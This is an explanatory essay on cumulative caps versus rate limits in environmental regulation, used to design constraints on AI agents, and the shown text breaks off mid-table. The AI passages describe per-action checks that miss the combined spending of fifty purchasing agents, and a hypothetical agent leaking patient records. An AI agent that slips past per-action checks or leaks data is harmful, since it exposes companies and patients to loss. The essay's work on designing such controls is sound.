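# Cumulative caps and rate limits in environmental regulation as models for constraints on AI

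## Stocks, flows and three kinds of environmental limit

Environmental regulators can limit how fast a harmful substance enters the air, a river or a human body (a *rate limit*) or how much of it enters in total (a *cumulative cap*). Carbon budgets for the climate, pollutant loads for rivers and dose limits for radiation workers are three long-running attempts to limit a total. Some AI researchers have begun to borrow these tools because AI systems now act in the world as well as answer questions, and the effects of their actions can add up.

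Most existing controls on AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as payment systems) check one action at a time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes how this can fail at a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line, can place orders of up to $50,000, and has a limit on how often it can order. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, where exposure is the loss that would remain after it had cancelled or recovered whatever it could. The agents normally buy at different times and stay well below that figure. Then a supplier's prices jump, buying immediately becomes the sensible choice for every agent, and they all buy. Every order passes its check, but if the company could recover none of the money, the sixth full-size order would break the $250,000 limit.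 In 300 simulations of this scenario with only the per-agent checks in place, total exposure exceeded the company's limit every time and averaged 2.4 times that limit.

A single agent can produce the same result if it works for long enough. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a paper on evaluating agent safety, says one of the main difficulties is that a sequence of harmless actions can combine into a significant risk. An evaluator has to track a long history to catch this, and rule-based checks often fail to do so. Environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI agents existed, so it helps to learn their vocabulary first.

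### Stocks, flows and the limits on them

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the carbon dioxide in the air or the mercury in a lake bed. A *flow* is an amount added or removed per unit of time. Simple bookkeeping connects them, which *Regulation Over Time*, an online textbook chapter, writes as an equation:

stock this year = β × stock last year + emissions this year

Here β is the share of the stock that remains from one year to the next. When β is 0, nothing carries over, and economists call the substance a pure flow pollutant. When β is 1, all past emissions remain in the stock.

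Most real pollutants lie between pure stocks and pure flows, and which label fits depends on the time scale. Lieb (2004), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*, notes that sulphur dioxide stays in the atmosphere for one to four days and carbon monoxide for one to three months. Both gases are strictly stocks, but over decades they behave like flows. Most river pollution also behaves like a flow, because the current would soon carry it away if the discharges stopped. Municipal waste is a stock because it accumulates in landfills, and Lieb also classes carbon dioxide as a stock because it stays in the air so long.

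Suppose a pond holds 100 kilograms of a metal that never breaks down, and a workshop adds more each month. The 100 kilograms are the stock, and the monthly addition is the flow. The regulator allows the workshop to release no more than 10 kilograms in any month, which is a rate limit, and no more than 80 kilograms in any calendar year, which is a cumulative cap. The calendar year is the cap's *window*, the period over which the regulator adds up releases before comparing them with the limit. An *allowance* is permission to use a stated part of a cap. The workshop is the pond's only polluter, so its allowance is the full 80 kilograms.

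If the workshop releases exactly 10 kilograms every month, it never breaks the monthly rule. But it reaches its yearly limit of 80 kilograms by the end of August, so its September release breaks the yearly rule, though an inspector who looked only at September would not detect the violation.

Some regulators let polluters move allowance between windows. *Banking* means saving unused allowance for later. If the workshop releases 65 kilograms in the first year, it may release 95 in the second. *Borrowing* means using later allowance now, so releasing 90 kilograms in the first year leaves 70 for the second. The two-year total is 160 kilograms either way, but the workshop releases the metal at different times.

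How much a yearly cap allows depends on which twelve-month periods it covers. Suppose the workshop releases nothing from January through April, 10 kilograms a month from May through the following August, and nothing for the rest of that second year. It has released 80 kilograms in each calendar year and obeyed both rules. Yet from September through August it put 120 kilograms into the pond, 50% more than the yearly cap. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the cap to every period of twelve consecutive months rather than to each calendar year.

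A cap that renews every January is a rate limit measured over a year. At 80 kilograms a year, a pond that starts with 100 kilograms of metal holds 900 after ten years, and the stock keeps rising for as long as the workshop stays open. To limit the total metal in the pond, the regulator needs a cap that never renews. If the workshop could discharge only 400 kilograms in total, for instance, the pond would never hold more than 500.

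### The three regimes

The carbon budget is the simplest of the three limits to define. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines it in its *Annex I Glossary* as the maximum cumulative net emissions of carbon dioxide, from all human activity worldwide, that would keep warming to a given level with a given probability. "Net" means emissions minus whatever people deliberately remove from the air. Counted from pre-industrial times, this is the total carbon budget; counted from a recent date, it is the remaining carbon budget. The count has no end date, so the cumulative total stops growing only when annual net emissions fall to zero. For warming of 1.5°C, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, against projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes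 in 2026 alone. For 2°C, the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) gave a much larger budget of 1,055 billion tonnes as of January 2026. The budget is a scientific estimate that binds nobody, and any division of it among countries or companies depends, as the IPCC notes, on equity and other value judgements.

A total maximum daily load (TMDL) is the most of one pollutant that may enter a body of water while the water still meets the standard for that pollutant. The US Clean Water Act requires TMDLs for rivers, lakes and other waters that fail their quality standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* explains that a state normally draws up the TMDL and the agency (EPA) approves it or, if it disapproves, must write a replacement. When drawing it up, the state divides the load among all sources, including natural background,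 and reserves a margin of safety in case the predictions are wrong. A weakness of TMDLs is that they "are not self-implementing", as an archived EPA page, *Total Maximum Daily Loads (303d)*, puts it. Whether a share is binding depends on the source. A sewage works or other "point source" needs a federal discharge permit, whose limits must be consistent with its share. For diffuse sources, governments rely on a mixture of regulation, subsidy and voluntary effort.

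Radiation dose limits apply to each person separately. *Occupational Dose Limits*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets the main limit for an adult worker at 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. The licensee, the organisation permitted to use radioactive material, is responsible for keeping doses within the limit. Where it has to monitor both, it must add the dose from radiation outside the body to the dose from material the worker has breathed in or swallowed. It must also reduce the worker's allowance for the year by any occupational dose received while working for someone else. Without that rule, a worker with two employers could receive the full annual limit from each.

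### Summing over time and summing over sources

Of the three, only the global carbon budget is a limit on a running total, though all three are commonly described that way. Everyone's emissions count against it, and the count never resets to zero.

A TMDL also adds up every source, but regulators state the result per day. After a federal appeals court ruled on the word "daily" in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* in April 2006, EPA wrote the memorandum *Establishing TMDL "Daily" Loads* to clarify what time unit it expected. Regulators don't carry one day's unused or excess load into a lifetime total for the river. If a pollutant builds up in the sediment, whoever calculates the load has to allow for that when choosing the daily figure.

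Dose limits cap the total dose a worker receives over a set period. In the United States that period is one year, so a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for forty years would accumulate 200 rem without a violation. The US rules retain a lifetime cap only for "planned special exposures", rare jobs that a licensee authorises in writing outside the normal limit. Doses from those jobs, together with any other doses above the limits, may not exceed five times the annual limit over a worker's life. Many other countries follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends a limit for workers of 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

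Older guidance did limit a worker's lifetime dose. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reproduces a 1975 table that gives the long-term limit as (N − 18) × 5 rem, where N is the worker's age. For a worker of 58 that comes to 200 rem, the same as forty years at today's annual limit, so the old formula was no stricter over a whole career. But under the old formula, a worker of 30 who had already received 60 rem could receive no more until the next birthday, whereas today's annual limit does not depend on doses from earlier years.

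The table sets out what each limit adds up.

| Limit | Which sources count | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining carbon budget | All human emissions worldwide, minus removals | From a stated date onward, with no end |
| Total maximum daily load | Every source of one pollutant to one body of water | One day |
| US occupational dose limit | One worker's occupational exposures, from all employers | One year |

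A limit can therefore sum over time, over sources, or over both, and a regulator has to make each choice separately. The workshop's yearly cap summed only over time, since the pond had one polluter. A TMDL sums over sources within one day. The dose limit sums to some extent over both, but only for each individual worker, so a licensee may not offset one worker's high dose with another's low one.

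One set of rules can set limits over several time windows. The US dose regulations also limit a worker's intake of soluble uranium to 10 milligrams in a week, because uranium is chemically poisonous as well as radioactive. For a worker who has declared a pregnancy, they limit the dose to the fetus to 0.5 rem over the whole pregnancy. The licensee must also try to avoid substantial variation above a uniform monthly rate, so the same exposure is subject to both a cumulative cap and something close to a rate limit.

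The period over which a limit applies can also change while its number stays the same. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material in the United States, proposed a process that would let workers exceed certain annual dose limits if their employers took specified steps and the doses stayed below limits covering several years. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reported that the dose limits were not changing, and that the agency wanted to drop the separate duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath them. Even if the annual figures stay the same, a worker who can exceed the figure in one year and make up for it in another has a different limit from before.

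Each of the fifty purchasing agents had its own limits, but nobody was adding up their purchases. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared *ledger*, a running record from which the company deducts a *charge* for each purchase before it goes through. This supplies the missing sum over sources, but does not by itself supply a sum over all time, because the budget replenishes. In the purchasing example the budget covers a single trading day, which makes it more like a TMDL than a carbon budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler write that short windows restrain sudden bursts and longer ones restrain sustained campaigns. A company worried about slow accumulation over a year would therefore also need an account covering a longer period.

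Proving that an AI system respects such a limit requires a *formal specification*, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough for a person or a program to check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the specification is one of three parts of a safety guarantee, along with a model of the system's surroundings and a verifier that checks one against the other. The verifier can check a rule such as "no order above $50,000" one order at a time, but a limit on total spending depends on every earlier order, so the same purchase may be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Friday. Standard specification languages cannot always express this kind of limit. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a summing operator to a language widely used for machines such as artificial pancreases, because the original language could not express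 the total time for which a condition had held. Such additions can also make checking harder. *Counting CTL* (2012) adds counts and sums to another standard logic, and for some of the resulting languages no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system meets its specification.

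## When harm follows the total and when it follows the rate

Whether a regulator should limit the total or the rate depends mostly on how quickly the harmful thing disappears. It helps to rewrite the earlier stock equation with d, the share of the stock that disappears each period, in place of β, the share that remains. With S(t) for the stock at the start of a period and E(t) for the amount added during it:

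S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + E(t)

Let K be the largest stock the regulator will accept. If d = 0, as with the metal in the pond, adding a constant E each period gives a stock of S(0) + E × t after t periods. This stock eventually exceeds any K, and a lower rate only makes that happen later. The regulator therefore has to cap total additions over all time at K − S(0).

If d is above zero, a bigger stock loses more each period. The stock stops changing when the loss, d × S, equals the addition, E, which happens at S = E/d. A stock that starts at or below K will stay there if no addition exceeds dK, even if the additions vary. This is because if S(t) is at most K and E(t) is at most dK, then S(t+1) is at most (1 − d)K + dK, which equals K, and the same step works for every later period. If the stock starts above K, say at 150 when K is 100, additions of exactly dK let it fall towards 100 without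 ever reaching it.

The table shows the stock for three values of d, with K = 100, a starting stock of zero, and an addition of 2 a day.

| Share disappearing each day | Day 10 | Day 50 | Day 200 | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 400 | Never |
| 0.001 | 19.9 | 97.6 | 363 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 16.1 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 40 |

With d = 0 the stock reaches the limit on day 50. With d = 0.05 it levels off at 40, and the regulator could allow up to 5 a day. A cumulative cap of 100 would then be needlessly strict, because it would stop all additions on day 50, when the stock would be only 37.

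The stock in the middle row decays slowly, losing a thousandth of itself each day. It levels off in theory, but it passes 100 on day 52, only two days after a stock that loses nothing. The safe rate for this stock is 0.1 a day. On day 10 the three stocks are still close together, so a regulator with only a short record of observations can learn little about which case applies.

### Carbon dioxide and methane

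Carbon dioxide behaves much like the case where d = 0. Warming rises almost in line with the total that people have ever emitted, even though oceans and plants absorb part of each year's emissions. Methane breaks down in about 12 years, so roughly 8% of it disappears each year. A cattle farm that emits one tonne of methane every year keeps about 12 tonnes in the air, however long it operates.

*A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference in terms of radiative forcing, the extra heating that a gas causes. Carbon dioxide's forcing depends largely on total emissions to date, while methane's depends on the current emission rate multiplied by the gas's lifetime. Steady methane emissions therefore hold methane's warming roughly steady, but steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding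 more warming.

Atmospheric methane is still rising. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts its concentration at 1,936 parts per billion in 2025, about 70 higher than in 2019. By the stock equation, methane is still entering the air faster than it breaks down. Some of the increase comes from wetlands, which emit more as the climate warms, and limits on farms or gas wells would not directly control those emissions.

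### GWP100 and GWP*

Governments often want a single figure for all greenhouse gases, so they convert methane into an "equivalent" amount of carbon dioxide. They usually do this with the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100), including when they report emissions to the United Nations. GWP100 compares the heat that a tonne of each gas traps over a century, and it counts a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

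The problem with GWP100 is that it gives a tonne of methane the same value whatever the source emitted before. *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) compares three sources that each emit one tonne of methane a year and differ only in their past emissions. The last two columns use GWP*, an alternative that several of the same scientists developed. All equivalents are in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

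| Source | Earlier methane emissions | GWP100 | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long established | 1 tonne a year | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| New | None | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| Halved | 2 tonnes a year | 28 | −98 | 7 |

GWP100 overstates the long-established source's effect on temperature by a factor of four. It understates the new source's effect by the same factor for the first 20 years. It also does not reflect the temporary cooling effect of the source that cut its emissions.

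GWP* starts from the stock equation's lesson that a rate of methane corresponds to a stock of carbon dioxide. If a new farm adds one tonne of methane a year for good, methane's forcing rises to a new level and stays there. A single large release of carbon dioxide does much the same. Allen and colleagues therefore equate a permanent increase of one tonne a year with a one-off release of 28 × 100 = 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and spread that release over the 20 years after the increase. A later version also allows for the climate's slow continuing response to methane that people emitted earlier:

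carbon dioxide equivalent this year = 112 × methane this year − 105 × methane 20 years ago

Smith and colleagues published updated coefficients in 2021. The formula gives zero when emissions are 6.25% lower than they were 20 years before, a fall of a little over 3% per decade. Faster cuts count as negative emissions, so a country can report negative methane emissions while its cows still produce a great deal of methane.

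Over a century, GWP100 and GWP* give roughly the same total for a new source. In slides for a workshop on emission metrics, the IPCC used a factor of 27 and got 2,700 tonnes after 100 years with both methods. But after 20 years, the total is 540 tonnes under GWP100 and 2,160 under GWP*. The difference matters to anyone trying to limit peak warming, since the peak may come well before the century is over.

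Allen and colleagues also checked GWP100 against emissions scenarios run through a simple climate model. In the four most ambitious scenarios, the cumulative GWP100 total rose by almost 1,000 billion tonnes after temperatures had largely stabilised. A budget measured in GWP100 would therefore keep shrinking even when there was little further warming.

### The dispute over fairness

Most critics of GWP* accept that it tracks global temperature well but object to its use for individual countries. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, argue that this use amounts to "grandfathering", or giving past polluters a right to go on polluting at the same level. In their calculations, switching to GWP* changed Australia's 2015 methane emissions per person from 4.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to −2.2, and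 Ireland's from 3.2 to −2.1, because their emissions had been falling. China's emissions per person were much lower but rising, so its figure went from 1.2 to 2.2.

Rogelj and Schleussner also saw a loophole. If New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would earn a credit under GWP* for extra carbon dioxide equal to about 2.5 times its entire carbon dioxide emissions in 2015. It could use the credit itself or perhaps sell it on a market where governments had set targets in GWP100. When they replaced each country's own past emissions with an equal share per person, New Zealand's methane emissions could reach 40 tonnes per person or more. They concluded that GWP* should be used only for the world as a whole.

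Cain and colleagues replied that a metric is for measuring warming, not for deciding who should stop causing it. Under GWP*, a country that holds its methane emissions steady is counted as adding little new warming, but the warming it has already caused remains in its cumulative total, where negotiators can take it into account. They also said that critics apply a double standard, expecting countries to undo warming from past methane by cutting emissions but not usually expecting them to undo warming from past carbon dioxide by removing it from the air. There may be good reasons to treat the two gases differently, such as cost, but these are matters of policy rather than measurement.

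The physics supports Cain and colleagues on the measurement, but a government that adopts "zero under GWP*" as its target is also making a choice about fairness. New Zealand has made that choice, and *Ireland urged not to follow New Zealand in changing methane targets* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that the country was the first to adopt a goal of "no additional warming", along with weaker methane targets for agriculture.

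Ireland has considered the same approach. Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*, calculate that it would leave Ireland's agricultural methane per person at more than six times an equal global share in 2050. They also object that each country's target assumes steep cuts by other countries, an assumption that fails if many countries adopt the same goal. They were replying to a comment by Wheatley, who had pointed out that Ireland's methane would still fall by 41%, compared with 24% for the European Union. Duffy and colleagues respond that Irish agricultural methane had risen by about 13% since 1990, while the EU's had fallen by more than 20%.

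Separate targets for the two gases would avoid much of this dispute. Myles Allen, one of the scientists who developed GWP*, supports them, according to The Irish Times' *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025). *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026), written by three climate scientists for Carbon Brief, also supports them. It proposes that a government choose a limit on peak warming, take its net-zero target for carbon dioxide as given, and calculate the smallest methane cut that would keep warming within the limit. It finds that without any methane cut, peak warming would exceed 1.85°C even under the most ambitious national net-zero targets. This approach puts a cumulative cap on carbon dioxide and a rate limit on methane. Countries would still have to agree on who makes the cuts.

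### When the total and the rate both matter

For some harms, neither the total nor the rate is enough. Early in the twentieth century the German chemist Fritz Haber, who worked on poison gas, proposed that a gas's effect depends on its concentration multiplied by the time a person breathes it:

C × t = constant effect

Under Haber's rule, 100 parts per million for 60 minutes does the same harm as 600 parts per million for 10 minutes, since both products are 6,000. For many gases this is wrong. In 1986 the toxicologist Wil ten Berge and colleagues examined deaths among animals exposed to about 20 gases and vapours, and found that a different formula fitted better:

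C^n × t = constant effect

The exponent n varied from about 0.8 to 3.5, depending on the substance. For ammonia it is about 2. With n = 2, the hour at 100 parts per million gives a toxic load of 100² × 60 = 600,000, and the ten minutes at 600 gives 600² × 10 = 3,600,000. The short exposure has six times the toxic load, although a person breathes the same total. It would not necessarily cause six times as many deaths, because the death rate does not rise in proportion to the load. A ten-minute exposure would have the same toxic load as the hour at about 245 parts per million.

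A limit on concentration alone also fails. By this formula, someone who stayed at 100 parts per million for 24 hours would have a load of 14.4 million, four times that of the ten-minute burst. The formula is less reliable over such long periods, since the body may clear the gas or repair some of the damage, but duration still matters. Radiation raises a similar problem, because regulators treat cancer risk as depending on the total dose, while some tissue damage appears only above a threshold.

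The exponent n determines how much it helps to spread a fixed total over time. Spreading it evenly over m times as long divides the load by m^(n−1). A burst is therefore worse than spreading the same total out when n is above 1, no different when n = 1, and milder when n is below 1.

### Three questions for the effects of AI systems

The same properties of each effect can guide the choice of limits on an AI system's actions. If an effect fades on its own, a rate limit can work, because the safe rate dK is above zero. If people can undo the effect, the limit can apply to what remains after they have done so, but the ledger should keep the charge until then. If a burst does more damage than the same amount spread out, the system needs a limit over a short window, whatever other limits it has.

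Leaked data mostly stays exposed, because nobody can reliably recall the copies. Suppose an AI customer-service agent reveals the medical records of two more patients each day. A rule that allows two a day would never stop it, and after 50 days it would have exposed 100 patients. Spreading the leak over a longer period doesn't help the patients, and may make it harder to notice. This calls for a cumulative cap that never renews, perhaps set at zero. Some leaked data, such as a card number that a bank can cancel, is less permanent than a diagnosis.

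Spent money doesn't come back on its own, but a company can sometimes recover it. An order that the company can cancel for a full refund puts little at risk, so it should count only slightly against the budget until the cancellation period ends, and more after that. The rate of spending matters too. A company might comfortably spend $250,000 over a year as revenue comes in, yet be unable to pay wages if its agents spend the same amount in a morning. It therefore needs both an annual budget and a tighter daily limit.

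A temporary slowdown is closest to the poison gas. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and an agent sends it 6,000 spread evenly over a minute, no queue forms. If the agent sends them all in ten seconds, 5,000 are still waiting when it stops, and the queue clears by itself in another 50 seconds. A limit of 100 requests a second would prevent the queue, provided nobody else is using the server, and a lifetime cap on requests would add nothing.

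Whether harm follows the total or the rate has to be judged separately for each effect, because one action can have several. If the slow server holds a hospital's records, the queue may clear within a minute, but a patient whose treatment was delayed may suffer permanent harm. The delay in the queue needs a rate limit, while the risk to patients needs a separate cumulative cap that doesn't reset when the server recovers.

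## Why limits on rates leave the total free to grow

Regulators often use rate limits even for harm that builds up, usually by limiting how much a company may emit for each unit it produces. The total then depends on a second number, which the limit doesn't control:

total = rate per unit × number of units

Suppose a regulator makes cement plants cut their emissions per tonne of cement by 3% every year, while cement output grows by 5% a year. After ten years the plants emit 26% less per tonne but make 63% more cement, so their total emissions are 20% higher even though every plant has obeyed the rule. To keep total emissions constant, the regulator would have to cut the permitted rate by 4.8% a year. In general, if output grows by a fraction g each year, the rate has to fall by a fraction g/(1 + g) each year.

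For a pollutant that never breaks down, cutting annual emissions may not be enough, because whatever is emitted accumulates. If output grows by 5% a year and the regulator cuts the limit on emissions per unit of output by 6% a year, annual emissions fall by about 1.3% a year. If that continued forever, cumulative emissions would still reach about 77 times the first year's emissions.

Rate limits can also be set per source. A limit on each factory doesn't stop new factories from opening, and a limit on each AI agent doesn't stop a company from running more agents.

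A lower rate can even increase the number of units, because efficient production is often cheaper and people buy more when prices fall. Economists call this the rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies it to computing. Between 2010 and 2018, the work done by the world's data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Efficiency kept pace because demand for each new service eventually levelled off. Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand for AI models that improve by computing for longer will not level off in this way, so companies will spend any savings on more computing. Their evidence is mostly about construction plans, so this is a forecast. They name a cap on total resource use and a tax as two effective responses.

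### How a fuel standard can raise emissions

In 2007 California's governor ordered a low-carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that companies sell. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) showed that such a standard could increase total emissions.

In their model, a company sells a high-carbon fuel, such as gasoline, and a low-carbon fuel, such as ethanol. It sells amounts q_H and q_L, which emit β_H and β_L per unit of energy. The standard, σ, lies between those two rates:

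(β_H × q_H + β_L × q_L) / (q_H + q_L) ≤ σ

The company can bring down its average by selling less gasoline or by selling more ethanol, and the most profitable course is to do both. The price of each fuel settles at:

price = cost of making one more unit + λ(β − σ)

Here β is the fuel's emissions rate, and λ is what the company would pay for permission to emit one more tonne. Gasoline's rate is above the standard, so the last term is positive and works like a tax. For ethanol the term is negative and works like a subsidy. But ethanol also emits carbon, so a policy aimed at the total would tax both fuels, with a smaller tax on ethanol.

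For example, suppose gasoline emits 1 tonne per unit of energy, ethanol emits 0.75, and drivers start with 100 units of gasoline and no ethanol. The standard limits average emissions to 0.95 tonnes per unit. Companies could meet it with 76 units of gasoline and 19 of ethanol, and emissions would fall from 100 tonnes to about 90. They could also meet it with 88 units of gasoline and 22 of ethanol, which would raise emissions to 104.5 tonnes. A rise is more likely when producers can easily increase ethanol production, when gasoline sales respond little to the implicit tax, and when the standard is lenient.

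Holland and colleagues then simulated the US fuel market of 2005 under a range of assumptions about how strongly supply and demand respond to prices. Emissions fell in every case but one, in which a standard that cut carbon per unit by 1% raised total emissions by 0.1%. In another scenario, a 10% cut in carbon per unit reduced emissions by 45%, because fuel became so expensive that people bought far less of it. A rise in emissions is therefore possible but unlikely on these assumptions. The simulations depend on ethanol being cleaner than gasoline, and some estimates put its emissions higher than gasoline's, especially when they include carbon released by changes in land use.

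With a 10% cut in the average carbon content of fuel, each tonne of avoided emissions cost between $307 and $2,272. A policy equivalent to a cap with tradable permits achieved the same reductions for between $60 and $868 a tonne. Sharing cars and driving less also cut emissions, but they don't count toward the standard because they don't lower the average carbon content of fuel. The standard did keep pump prices lower than the cap would have, which may explain some of its political appeal.

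Holland and colleagues say their analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate when the real target is a level. Their examples include schools judged by pass rates, which can raise those rates by entering fewer weak students. They cite South Africa, where the pass rate in school-leaving exams rose after 1997 while the number of students who passed fell slightly.

### Intensity limits and absolute caps

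An intensity limit restricts emissions per unit of output, and an absolute cap restricts the total amount emitted. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, point out that the two are identical if the government knows future output. Suppose it knows that GDP will be $2,000 billion and wants to limit emissions to 200 million tonnes. It can set a cap of 200 million tonnes or a limit of 100 tonnes per million dollars of GDP. Either rule requires the same cuts at the same cost.

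The rules lead to different results only when the forecast is wrong. Ellerman and Sue Wing used an economic model to simulate Germany in 2010 under its share of the European Union's commitment in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The table shows emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon and the carbon price (the cost of cutting the last tonne) in 1995 dollars.

| Yearly growth, 1995–2010 | Emissions, absolute cap | Carbon price, absolute cap | Emissions, intensity limit | Carbon price, intensity limit |
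|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 215 | $324 | 255 | $173 |
| 2.4% (expected) | 215 | $148 | 215 | $148 |
| 0.7% | 215 | $0 | 171 | $122 |

With fast growth, the absolute cap held emissions at 215 million tonnes but more than doubled the carbon price. The intensity limit kept the price much steadier but let emissions rise by 40 million tonnes. With slow growth, the absolute cap required no effort, while the intensity limit still forced emissions down to 171 million tonnes. So the intensity limit is the stricter rule when growth is slow.

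A government can also combine the two:

permitted emissions = (1 − η) × absolute cap + η × intensity limit × actual GDP

The government chooses η between 0 (a pure cap) and 1 (a pure intensity limit). With η = 0.5, Germany's permitted emissions in the fast-growth case would be 235 million tonnes, halfway between the cap's 215 and the intensity limit's 255.

Ellerman and Sue Wing argue that intensity limits can reduce emissions, contrary to a common claim, and that a series of them can follow any planned path if the permitted intensity falls faster than the economy grows. They also suggest that countries unsure of their future growth may agree to an intensity limit after refusing a cap. This is a real advantage, since a cap has no effect if no country accepts it. But, as they acknowledge, only absolute caps fix cumulative emissions. If the economy grew faster than expected for a decade, a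 government using intensity limits would have to notice the excess emissions and tighten later limits to compensate.

### China's carbon market

China's national emissions trading system is the world's largest test of the intensity approach. Trading began in 2021 with power generation, and the system expanded to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. A company must surrender an allowance for each tonne it emits, and it can buy allowances or sell spare ones. The government gives companies free allowances according to their output, using a benchmark for emissions per unit.

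Suppose the benchmark for a power plant is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A plant that generates 1 million megawatt-hours receives 800,000 allowances, and if it generates 1.2 million it receives 960,000. If it emits 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the extra generation raises its surplus from 50,000 allowances to 60,000. A plant that emits less than the benchmark can therefore sell more allowances by generating more power, which is the same implicit subsidy that the fuel standard gives to ethanol.

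Emissions covered by the system rose from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024, according to environment ministry figures reported by S&P Global. The system therefore allowed growth, though these figures don't show what emissions would have been without it. Global Times' *China’s cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026) quotes a vice minister as saying that coal and other thermal power cut about 530 million tonnes of emissions between 2021 and 2025. Both figures could be right if the vice minister was comparing actual emissions with what less efficient plants would have emitted.

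By September 2026, China's national carbon market covered about 8.3 billion tonnes a year, more than 65% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). It still had no absolute cap. The allocation plan that the Ministry of Ecology and Environment issued that month keeps allowances free and intensity-based for all four sectors through 2026, according to Lexis China's *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026).

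The change to absolute caps is official policy, however. ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope* describes guidelines from August 2025 under which sectors with fairly stable emissions will move to absolute caps as early as 2027. Companies in those sectors will no longer automatically receive more allowances when they produce more. The Chinese government wants a cap-and-trade system by 2030 in which it auctions some allowances and gives away others. In LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026), analysts forecast that only some sectors will switch from 2027.

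Starting with stable sectors makes the change easier, for the reason Ellerman and Sue Wing give. Where a government can predict output well, an absolute cap and an intensity limit require nearly the same cuts, so a cap is unlikely to bring unexpected costs. But because the cuts are so similar, the first caps will probably change emissions least. They will have more effect if one of those sectors starts to grow again.

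China's national targets remain rates. Climate Cooperation China's *China sets out how it intends to peak carbon emissions before 2030* reports a planned 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030, with no binding cap on the national total. If the economy grew by 4.5% a year, China could meet that target while its emissions rose by 3.4% over the five years. Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026) reports a target for the industries in the trading system of around a 3% cut per unit of product. Output growth of just over 3% across the five years would cancel that cut.

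China's emissions will not necessarily rise. The country has pledged that they will peak before 2030, and an analysis cited in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the new five-year plan found that they had been "flat or falling" since March 2024. But the intensity targets would not prevent them from growing again.

### What rate limits do well

A cap on the total can't fully replace rate limits. Rate limits can prevent short bursts that a yearly cap would allow, like the ten minutes of ammonia described earlier. They also protect people near a source when companies can trade allowances, because a trade can move pollution to one town without changing the regional total.

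A regulator can also set a rate limit without a forecast. Setting a cap requires guessing how much the economy will grow, and, as the German example shows, a wrong guess can make the cap very expensive or useless. A rate limit is also simpler to check, because an inspector can measure one chimney and decide whether its owner has broken the rule without knowing what any other factory did that year. Enforcing a shared cap requires reliable records from every source.

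Rate limits also let total emissions rise when demand jumps. Southern California capped total emissions of certain air pollutants under a trading programme called RECLAIM. During the state's electricity crisis, critics argued that the rigid limits were helping to push up power prices, and Holland and colleagues write that the dispute almost destroyed the programme. A limit on emissions per unit of electricity would have let power plants generate more electricity, but people would have breathed more pollution.

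### Charging a price instead

Many economists prefer a third option, which is to charge polluters for each tonne they emit. This fixes the cost of emitting another tonne, which is uncertain under a cap, but it no longer fixes the total.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxing pollution with capping its quantity, for a regulator who has to choose before knowing how much cuts will cost. Which works better depends on how quickly the cost of cutting another tonne rises as polluters cut more, and how quickly the benefit of cutting another tonne falls.

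Suppose a regulator expects the first tonne of cuts to cost $1, the second $2, and so on, and values the fiftieth tonne at $50. It expects the same result whether it orders 50 tonnes of cuts or charges polluters $50 for each tonne they emit. Then every tonne turns out to cost $20 more to cut. Under the order, polluters still cut 50 tonnes, and the last one costs $70. Under the charge, they stop at 30, because beyond that, paying the charge is cheaper than cutting. The table shows which rule comes closer to the best outcome.

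| Benefit of cutting one more tonne | Best cut after the surprise | Cut under the order | Cut under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
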